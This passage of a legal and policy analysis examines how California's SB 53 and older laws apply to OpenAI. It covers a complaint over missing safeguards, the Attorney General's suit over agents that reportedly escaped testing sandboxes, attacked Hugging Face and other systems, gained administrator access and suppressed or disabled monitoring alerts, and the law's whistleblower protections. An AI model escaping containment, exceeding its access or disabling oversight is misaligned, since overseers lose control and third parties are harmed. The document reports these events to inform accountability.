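Even if OpenAI's reading is correct, the two sides also dispute whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI based its conclusion on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is reasonable evidence against OpenAI's conclusion but not decisive, because a model can do well on a benchmark without being able to work independently for as long as OpenAI had in mind.

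The ambiguity helps OpenAI defend itself against allegations of both kinds of violation. To show that OpenAI broke the framework, the Attorney General would first have to show what the framework required, and a judge may hesitate to penalise a company under a rule with two plausible meanings. To show that OpenAI made a misleading statement about its compliance, he would have to overcome the good-faith exception, which is an obvious defence for a company that relied on a plausible reading of its own text.

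However, there is a good argument for resolving the ambiguity against OpenAI, which wrote the framework and could have corrected it before the release. Courts often resolve ambiguities in a contract against the party that drafted it, and a similar rule would suit SB 53, because otherwise a developer could benefit from its own poor drafting. The statute contains no such rule, so a court would have to decide whether to adopt one.

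A related problem is that the developer is the first to judge whether a clarification changes its framework. If OpenAI's clarification changed what the framework required, OpenAI arguably had to publish a modified framework and justify the change within 30 days. It had no such duty if the clarification only explained what the framework had always meant.

The complaint would have been much easier to assess if the framework had made a more precise promise, such as that OpenAI would monitor every internal use of any model with high cyber risk for signs of deception, whatever the model's level of autonomy. An outsider could then have looked for that monitoring in the system card, and the Attorney General could have asked for the records, without either needing to establish how autonomous the model was.

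The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. In his view, a developer basically has to choose a safety plan, describe it honestly, and either follow it or change it. He is right that the standard is low, but it can still be hard to enforce when a company is judged against its own safety plan.

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law, including the laws on AI, but could not confirm or deny any investigation. Such secrecy is normal for a prosecutor and can protect an inquiry, but it left the Midas Project unable to tell whether anyone was examining its evidence or whether the office agreed with the group's reading of the framework.

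The complaint may still have been worth making, because OpenAI has now publicly tied the safeguards to long-range autonomy and explained why it thought GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. If OpenAI releases a model with both long-range autonomy and high cyber risk, it will find it harder to argue that the framework is ambiguous.

### The state's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion

Bonta's office announced an investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in September 2026. On 16 November he sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. He argued that the intrusion was "entirely foreseeable", as Lecher reported in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

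Much of the case concerns safety claims. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and that its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, were strong enough to keep models from breaking out and doing damage. He argues that OpenAI actually removed safeguards deliberately for testing, used an environment with exploitable flaws, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said that it learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

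Some of these assurances will be easier to test than others. A company can defend a promise of "appropriate" safeguards as a matter of opinion. A promise of constant oversight is more specific, and OpenAI's account of how it learned about the attack is strong evidence against it. The promise of robust monitoring falls in between. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A company could regard this as robust because it is standard in the industry, but an ordinary reader might take "robust" to mean something much stricter.

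Bonta also alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the filing. His argument resembles the Midas Project's, but he can point to an actual failure and demand OpenAI's internal records.

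The complaint also describes other incidents, including unauthorised access to databases of widely used code and to a foreign government's health data. In another, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

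After the July intrusion, KQED asked how often models had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. Bonta's figures suggest that OpenAI kept at least half of its known incidents from the public, which partly answers the question for one company. The figures do not show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. An agent that briefly reached a public website is a much smaller problem than one that attacked a hospital database.

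The gap also does not prove that OpenAI misled anyone. The Cal OES decision shows that SB 53 does not require a developer to report every loss of control, and not mentioning an incident is different from making a false statement about it. The gap would matter more if OpenAI had presented the 27 incidents as a complete list, or had described its containment as reliable while knowing of dozens of failures.

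The two sides also dispute the evidence OpenAI has provided. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena that Bonta served on OpenAI on 30 September. He alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply". He says the company supplied some public information and blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. He sued less than seven weeks after serving the subpoena.

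This dispute shows that a complaint to the Attorney General may not bring the facts out quickly, because even he may have to ask a judge to make a company hand over its records. The lawsuit improves his position because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Some of that evidence may become public in court filings or at a trial, though OpenAI can ask the court to seal sensitive material.

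OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour by agents. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

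Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents, so the point about other labs could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable by industry standards. It is a weaker answer to the claim of deception, because a problem being common does not excuse a company for telling the public it has that problem under control. OpenAI's openness may also give the state evidence. Boone notes that Bonta cites the company's October disclosure that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

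Bonta has yet to prove his allegations. The complaint presents them "on information and belief", the usual wording when a plaintiff does not have first-hand knowledge of the facts.

### Why the older laws are useful

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs outlining the case cite SB 53, even though that law specifically penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk and failures to follow a framework.

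Bonta may still be able to use SB 53 indirectly. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California courts generally let a plaintiff prove an "unlawful" practice by showing a breach of another statute. He could therefore argue under that law that OpenAI broke SB 53, without separately claiming SB 53's penalties.

The older Unfair Competition Law also avoids several of the obstacles that the Midas Project's complaint faced. SB 53 covers a misleading statement only if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. OpenAI could answer that an assurance about a sandbox concerned ordinary security, and that the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. The Unfair Competition Law has no such threshold. When the Attorney General sues over a fraudulent practice, he must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not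 that the company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on the statement. Good faith is therefore much less useful as a defence.

The Unfair Competition Law covers a wider range of misleading statements than SB 53, as one of OpenAI's statements about the July intrusion shows. According to Xinhua's summary, OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its own customers' datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers, but a reader could easily conclude that no customer data was affected at either company. SB 53 would apply only if OpenAI's statement misled people about catastrophic risk or the framework, whereas a court applying the Unfair Competition Law could ask only whether the statement was likely to deceive people.

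Attorney General Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it improperly obtained and give up profits from the alleged violations. The order to change its practices may be the most valuable of these, because OpenAI would need a judge's permission to abandon safeguards that a court had ordered. It can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes. According to Headwaters Wire, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October.

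Financial penalties under the Unfair Competition Law depend on how the court counts violations, each of which can cost each defendant up to $2,500. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by both defendants, the maximum would be $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. But courts can use other methods, for example counting each misleading communication. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation. Because OpenAI has so many users, the method of counting could greatly affect the total.

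These laws are far from a perfect fit for the case. MLex (2026) reported in August that some observers saw a mismatch between consumer-protection law and accidents in internal tests of products that are not on sale. Nobody had bought the unreleased model, so it is hard to identify a customer whom its testing deceived. Bonta's best answer is probably that OpenAI's customers and the public heard its general assurances about safety and might have behaved differently without them. He could also argue that the testing was unfair or unlawful, a claim that does not require deception.

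The nuisance claim does not require a customer. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by a community or a considerable number of people, and a court can order the party responsible to end it. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers everyone who depends on computers connected to the internet. Courts have more often applied this law to polluted rivers or blocked roads, where the interference is easy to see. However, in 2017 a California appeal court upheld nuisance liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of the danger. That precedent may help Bonta, but the lead paint was already on the walls, whereas much of the danger from OpenAI's testing lies in attacks that might happen later.

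Bonta has another source of influence over OpenAI that he lacks over most of its competitors, because OpenAI began as a charity and the Attorney General supervises charitable assets in California. When the company restructured in 2025, his office negotiated concessions on its use of charitable assets and on prioritizing safety, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). An outsider with evidence that OpenAI is neglecting safety could cite those concessions as well as SB 53.

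Other states can use their own consumer laws. MLex reported that Alabama's Attorney General, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face intrusion, more than a month before Bonta did in September. A researcher who gets no answer in California may therefore find another official willing to look at the evidence, even in a state without a frontier AI law. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, told MLex that transparency should ideally come before a serious incident and not "after the fact".

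### Private lawsuits

Four days before Bonta's suit, a coalition of nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop further development of the most advanced models. The Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the coalition relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

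These warnings are interesting evidence because they come from the people who know the technology best. But they may not help much with a claim of deception, because openly describing a product as dangerous is almost the opposite of hiding the danger. The coalition would have a better argument if it could show that the same company had made reassuring statements elsewhere, or that it is unfair to impose such a risk on the public at all.

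The Attorney General can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. A private plaintiff must first show standing, the right to bring the case. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, the plaintiff must have suffered an actual injury and lost money or property because of the practice in question, so fear of a future catastrophe is not enough.

In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that an organisation could have standing if it had diverted staff time or other resources to counter an unfair practice. The spending must serve the organisation's existing mission, and the cost of the lawsuit does not count. A consumer group that had spent months helping people respond to AI-driven attacks might qualify. A group that had mostly campaigned against AI development in general would probably find it harder to connect its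 spending to a particular company's unlawful conduct.

Public-nuisance law has a similar limit, because a private person can sue only over an injury different from the general public's. Hugging Face could meet that requirement far more easily than a worried internet user.

In September 2025, a federal court in Hawaii found that a plaintiff without such an injury lacked standing to sue OpenAI, according to Midpage's summary of *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt, an AI safety advocate, had asked the court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in the state until it adopted safety measures. Hunt's five claims included public nuisance, defective design and failure to warn, and Hunt described harm to Hawaii's economy, culture and safety. The court dismissed one claim for good and allowed Hunt to try again with the other four.

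The decision does not bind California's courts, and federal standing rules differ from the state's, but the case illustrates a difficulty with using private lawsuits to prevent catastrophes. The more widely a risk is shared, the harder it is for one person to show an individual injury, and if a safety measure succeeds, the injury never occurs.

A private plaintiff with standing gains some of the Attorney General's advantages, including the power to demand documents. The plaintiff could try to use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 reserves its civil penalties for the Attorney General, but it does not clearly forbid this indirect use, so a court would have to decide whether to allow it. Even then, the plaintiff could win only a court order and the return of money under the Unfair Competition Law, not damages or civil penalties.

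### Giving the state its own evidence

The Midas Project and Bonta faced the same basic problem because the company held most of the evidence. California might have begun to address this earlier if Newsom had signed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that, very roughly, the vetoed bill would have brought state AI policy forward by two years.

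California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two narrower laws in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess the safety of AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. He has ordered state agencies to implement both laws quickly.

These laws could give the Attorney General a better starting point than a company's own summary. If a registered auditor found that a developer had not done the monitoring in its framework, the Attorney General would have expert evidence of a specific breach. This depends largely on whether developers must give auditors access. The Government Operations Agency's November 2026 report recommended making independent testing compulsory, which suggests that the September laws leave at least some of this voluntary.

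The agency wrote its report with advice from four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. It recommended that the state set minimum safety standards and that independent testing continue through training, development and deployment. It also proposed that companies prepare verified ways to shut down their models, which the state could order them to use in an emergency. Another proposal would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

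State standards would help most with a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could still argue about what a state rule means, but it could not claim special knowledge of what the legislature or agency intended. Outsiders could also apply the same standard to every developer instead of learning each company's framework. However, a legislature or agency may choose the wrong safeguards or fall behind the technology, which is the main reason for letting developers write their own rules. Minimum state standards, supplemented by developers' own frameworks, seem a sensible compromise.

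Compulsory testing would also need rules about its scope. If the law required companies to admit auditors, those auditors could more easily refuse limits like the ones METR and Redwood Research accepted from OpenAI, but only if they also had a legal right to the relevant records. Outsiders would benefit most if auditors also published their main findings, since a confidential audit could leave outsiders with only the developer's word that it had passed.

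AB 1, the December bill, would let Cal OES order disclosures about incidents. That power would not have helped the Midas Project, because its complaint was about a missing safeguard and no incident had yet occurred.

Local governments are unlikely to fill the gaps because, according to the law firm O'Melveny, SB 53 overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

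### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by passing a law that overrides state rules on frontier AI, but it has so far been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal for federal legislation to displace many of them.

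An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Trump has since laid out a self-regulatory safety framework, which companies were starting to adopt by October 2026. A voluntary framework does not displace state law either. On 18 November, Newsom was still accusing the federal government of failing to create any meaningful oversight of AI, and California was preparing to expand its rules.

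If Congress overrode only state rules written specifically for AI, SB 53 would no longer apply, but the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law might. Bonta's suit could then continue, at least in part, while a complaint like the Midas Project's would lose its main legal basis. A broader federal law could stop both the suit and the complaint.

Transparency laws also face a risk in court. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the First Amendment's free speech protections, which limit the government's power to make companies speak. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports legal experts' concern that an appeals court ruling could undermine other transparency laws.

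SB 53's ban on misleading statements would probably survive a First Amendment challenge, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial speech. The law's publication duties are more vulnerable to one. If a court struck those down and left the ban in place, developers would still have to avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the safest way to comply would be to publish less.

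## Whistleblower protection under SB 53

Employees can sometimes show what a company knew when it made a safety claim, which outsiders disputing the claim can rarely do. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's framework with its published safety report, but it could not check internally for the missing safeguards. An engineer who worked on them would have known whether they existed. Internal evidence also bears on SB 53's good-faith exception, because a message may show that the person who approved a reassuring statement had already read the bad results.

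SB 53 added a chapter to California's Labor Code to protect employees who pass on such information. The chapter supplements section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law, which protects employees in every industry who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to correct the problem. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) complained, in comments on its page *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), that the Governor's expert group had left this law out of its draft report. The omission matters because the general law fills several of the gaps in SB 53.

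### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Someone who tests models for dangerous biological knowledge almost certainly qualifies. It is much less clear whether the definition includes a software engineer who spends one day a month on safety.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* sets out a broad and a narrow reading of who the law protects. On the broad reading, anyone with some responsibility for information security could qualify. The Labor Code chapter's own definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights if it leads to a loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. On the narrow reading, only the members of a safety team who deal with catastrophic risks would qualify. The institute thinks that the law probably covers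 most employees whose work relates to AI safety, and that a court may have to decide. Until one does, some employees cannot be sure they are protected before they speak up.

SB 53's whistleblower protections do not cover contractors, although developers often hire them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model). A contractor who works full-time for one developer might persuade a court that they are really an employee. California law presumes that workers are employees unless the company shows otherwise, but this presumption has many exceptions.

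Nothing in SB 53's whistleblower chapter would prevent a developer from retaliating against outside evaluators by ending their access to its models. If a METR researcher told the Attorney General about something they had seen at OpenAI, OpenAI could not fire the researcher, who works for METR, but it could stop giving METR access.

The employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large frontier developer. That count is almost a year old, but it shows that employees at other companies may have found it hard to tell whether the chapter applied to them.

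### What they can report, and to whom

A covered employee can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can also report that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by misleading the public or ignoring its own framework.

In both cases the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows the danger or the breach. They do not have to prove it or be right. Suppose an OpenAI employee had told the Attorney General in early August that the company had unlawfully failed to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Cal OES later took the view that no report was due, but the employee could still have had reasonable cause to believe one was, especially if they had seen the faked logs.

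Danger is the harder of the two to establish, because the threshold for catastrophic risk is so high. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to a single person. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they came from separate incidents. The definition also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large. A tester who found that a model made it much easier for criminals to shut down hospitals might therefore not be protected for reporting it under this part of the law, unless the company had also made a misleading statement or broken its framework.

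The Labor Code chapter is broader than the rest of SB 53 in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model a frontier developer works on, including models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

The right to report a breach is more useful for disputing a safety claim. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Governor's expert group had warned that a company could release a model in violation of its own safety policy without breaking any law. An employee who reported this could not easily rely on section 1102.5. Now a large developer that breaks its published framework also breaks state law, so section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the breach to the right person. Even an accountant with no safety role would be protected for reporting that the company had never paid for a promised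 outside test. The Institute for Law & AI regards the wider range of reportable problems as SB 53's major success on whistleblowing.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Inside the company, it protects disclosures to anyone with authority over the employee and to other covered employees who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and both the institute and Luskin's *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) question whether the term includes Congress. This gap matters because former AI company employees have already taken safety concerns to the Senate.

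Covered employees can also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review. Officials handling a call must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains. The Institute for Law & AI seems to overlook this rule when it criticises the external channels for lacking any confidentiality requirement. But the rule covers only the initial review, and the Attorney General may later share a covered employee's report with lawmakers and other government bodies. Before doing so, he must weigh the same risks that Cal OES weighs when it forwards an incident report, but these do not include the risk of exposing the employee's identity.

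### Contracts, notices and the anonymous channel

SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from having a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure the act protects. It also prohibits the developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a disclosure protected by Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law. Section 1102.5 already prohibited such rules and policies, but SB 53 explicitly adds contracts.

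The ban on contracts responds to a real problem. William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, told a Senate hearing that employees would lose all their equity in the company if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. They also had to keep the agreement secret. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, notes that SB 53 does not mention such threats to equity. The ban may still cover some of them, since a clause that took away an employee's shares for talking to the Attorney General would fairly clearly be a way of preventing a disclosure. A clause that punished only public criticism would be harder to challenge. SB 53 also does not specify whether someone remains a covered employee after leaving, which is when companies tend to ask for these agreements.

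Developers must tell covered employees about their rights. They can display a notice in every workplace, give it to new staff and periodically send it to remote workers. Alternatively, they can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it. An annual notice could also give employees good evidence that they are covered, because a company that sends one has to decide who its covered employees are.

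Large frontier developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" for anonymous disclosures. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the disclosure on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the disclosure.

These duties are unusually specific for SB 53. A covered employee who complains internally is entitled to a monthly update, while a member of the public who reports an incident to Cal OES may never hear back. The quarterly reports also make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody told them about a problem. But the company investigates itself, and SB 53 does not require it to send the complaint to any public authority.

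The Institute for Law & AI identifies several other weaknesses. The internal reporting process could count as "reasonable" even if it is run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company. SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous complaint. In a small team, this may take little effort because only two or three people may have seen a particular test result.

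The test for using the channel is also easier to meet than the test for protection afterwards. An employee may use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a breach, but SB 53 protects them against retaliation only if they had reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could use the channel as the law intended, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

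### What happens after retaliation

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue the developer. The employee must first show that their disclosure was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the developer's action against them, though it does not have to be the main reason. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

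The second step is demanding for the company. If an employee had a mediocre performance review in March, reported that test results were missing in April and lost her job in May, the company could not win just by pointing to the review. It would need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway. A similar rule applies in suits under section 1102.5.

Before the case is decided, a court must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. It must also consider the risk that retaliation will deter other covered employees from speaking up. An order granting this relief stays in force during an appeal. The company can still discipline the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

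A court may award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. It is less clear whether the employee can recover damages under SB 53 itself, because the chapter refers to civil actions, injunctions and fees but does not expressly mention damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees may sue for damages, whereas Luskin criticises the law for lacking compensatory and punitive damages. In practice this may make little difference to someone who loses their job, because SB 53 leaves other remedies intact. California courts can award both compensatory and punitive damages for firing an employee in violation of public policy.

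Public penalties for retaliation are much weaker. The $1 million civil penalty for making misleading statements or failing to follow a safety framework does not apply. The state's Labor Commissioner can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in that much about every ten minutes. Private lawsuits are therefore likely to be the main deterrent, and their effect depends heavily on whether employees are willing to spend years in court.

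### A safety tester's options

Suppose a tester at a large frontier developer checks whether a new model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, and it does in three of her ten rounds of testing. The system card reports only the other seven rounds and concludes that the model is well below the company's danger threshold. She suspects that the company has misled the public.

She first tells her manager. SB 53 protects her because he has authority over her, and section 1102.5 does too if she reasonably believes that the omission was unlawful. Section 1102.5 applies even if the manager already knew about the three rounds, because the California Supreme Court held in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023) that it protects employees who report violations their employer already knows about. A court would probably interpret SB 53 the same way. Telling a fellow tester who has no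 power to investigate would be riskier, since neither law clearly covers it.

If the manager shows her records proving that a software fault spoiled the three rounds, she may no longer have reasonable cause to believe the card is misleading. If he tells her to drop the subject, her case becomes stronger.

She then goes to the Attorney General, which she could have done without speaking to her manager first. Both laws protect her. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" but does not address whether she may copy confidential files to support it, and the company might argue that it fired her for taking the files. Describing the files precisely may be safer than copying them and nearly as useful, because the Attorney General can subpoena them once he knows which to request.

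She might also consider reporting to Cal OES, which already receives the company's confidential risk summaries. SB 53 does not list Cal OES as a recipient for whistleblower reports. The general whistleblower law would protect her because Cal OES is a government agency, but only if she is reporting a violation of the law. Her report might still achieve little, since the Cal OES portal is for critical safety incidents and a missing test result is not one.

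Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects the tester if she calls a journalist. The Institute for Law & AI notes that this is true even if the danger is imminent. If the Attorney General does not act on her report, she has to either stay quiet or risk her job by publicly correcting the claim the company made to the public.

She would have less protection if she believed the model was dangerous but had no reason to think the company had broken the law. The table shows how her protection would change, and how it would differ for a colleague who is not a covered employee. The table applies if they have reasonable cause for their belief and the danger meets SB 53's definition.

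| Recipient | Covered employee reporting a breach of SB 53 | Covered employee reporting danger only | Other employee reporting a breach of SB 53 | Other employee reporting danger only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Neither |
| Attorney General | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Neither |
| Cal OES | Section 1102.5 | Neither | Section 1102.5 | Neither |
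| Journalist | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |

An employee who wants to dispute a safety claim should therefore describe the problem as a breach of SB 53 if the facts allow it. This may require legal advice, since an engineer will often notice that something is dangerous long before working out which rule it breaks.

### The late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 would have protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Between 2 and 5 September 2025, amendments removed contractors and limited the new protections to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, which campaigns for public oversight of technology, had backed an early draft but criticised the narrower version.

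The official summaries did not make the change especially clear. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for members voting on the amended bill, lists the removal of contractors but not the new limit on which employees qualify, and it describes the protection as if it applied to any employee. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the correct definition and warned that outside auditors and red-teamers would have no protection.

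The San Francisco Public Press compares SB 53 unfavourably with federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect contractors as well as employees and cover any safety hazard. California's health care law even protects patients who report unsafe conditions. These comparisons are a good answer to Senator Scott Wiener, who said that protecting reports about a practice that may be legal was new.

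A covered employee can report any breach of SB 53, whether or not it has hurt anyone. The investigation therefore goes too far when it concludes that SB 53 protects employees only after harm has occurred, except for those who predict a catastrophe. It appears to treat the list of critical safety incidents as a list of what employees may report, but that list helps determine who is a covered employee. Wiener was right to tell the news organisation that protection applies "before or after" harm.

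Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy argued that a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove that a risk would cause enough damage. This overstates the legal standard, which is reasonable cause and well short of proof, but the uncertainty she describes is a real deterrent. Few employees can estimate whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60, and a wrong guess could end their careers.

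The Institute for Law & AI reaches a more favourable conclusion, largely because it reads SB 53 together with the general whistleblower law. On that reading, the September amendments did little to weaken an ordinary employee's ability to report a false safety claim. They did much more harm to contractors, whom neither law protects, and to employees outside safety roles who are worried about something dangerous but legal.

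Wiener has not given a detailed explanation for the amendments. He told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people and organisations involved. His communications director, Erik Mebust, told Winshell that the changes came out of discussions with the Governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

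Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, said that AI companies had raised concerns about bad publicity and the exposure of proprietary information. He thought that if the law protected more people, more of them might use it unfairly against the companies. Encode wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concern for their trade secrets seriously.

The trade-secret argument is a weak reason to exclude contractors. The final law protects only disclosures to managers and public authorities, and it exempts covered employees' reports to the state from public-records requests. A red-teamer who confidentially told the Attorney General about a missing test result would pose little threat to a company's secrets. The concern about unfair use is more serious, because contracts often end and any contractor who had complained might sue when theirs was not renewed. California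 could limit that risk by protecting only contractors who test models or safeguards for catastrophic risk.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to any special whistleblower law for AI. They argued that existing law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct, and that a "brightline threshold" was necessary because researchers often disagree about what is risky. A rule based on illegality would be easier to apply, but it would not protect an employee who reported a serious danger that no law yet addressed. Such dangers are quite likely in a field that changes this quickly.

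### Use of the law by December 2026

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public record of a disclosure by a covered employee or of a retaliation lawsuit under SB 53's whistleblower chapter. No developer seemed to have publicly attributed a change in its whistleblower policy to the law. Greenberg Traurig had advised employers to update their policies and contracts, including those with contractors, but companies can make such changes without announcing them.

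The closest public case concerns events before the law took effect. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, sued xAI and its owner SpaceX in June 2026. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim repeatedly warned that the company's chatbot, Grok, could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and proposed stronger tests and training to make it refuse dangerous requests. He alleges that his supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, called AI safety "useless" and fired him on 15 September 2025, the week he planned to present his concerns to the company's leaders.

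xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim, who has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, is seeking unspecified damages.

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks after Kim lost his job, so Kim is relying mainly on the general law and on a claim of wrongful termination. He therefore has to connect his safety concerns to violations of the law. His complaint argues, for example, that Grok's answers about weapons could break rules on arms proliferation. Under SB 53, a covered employee could argue that the model posed a catastrophic danger without making that connection.

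SB 53 might not have fully protected Kim. He worked on safety alongside his job leading a team that built research tools, so xAI could have disputed whether he was a covered employee. His complaints about Grok's political and racial bias would not have met the definition of catastrophic risk. He also took some of his concerns to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, and those conversations might not have counted as protected disclosures if Hendrycks was neither an employee nor someone with authority over Kim.

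Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented a model in August 2025 to avoid testing that EU rules required, until Musk intervened. Section 1102.5 covers violations of federal, state and local law, so it is unclear whether it would protect a California employee who reported only a breach of EU law. The EU does have its own reporting tool and whistleblower rules.

The lack of public cases under SB 53 is weak evidence of how often employees use it. An employee who complains through an internal channel may get the problem fixed without anyone outside the company knowing. The Attorney General can open an investigation based on a tip and never mention the tip in court. Retaliation disputes may also end in a private settlement or in arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge.

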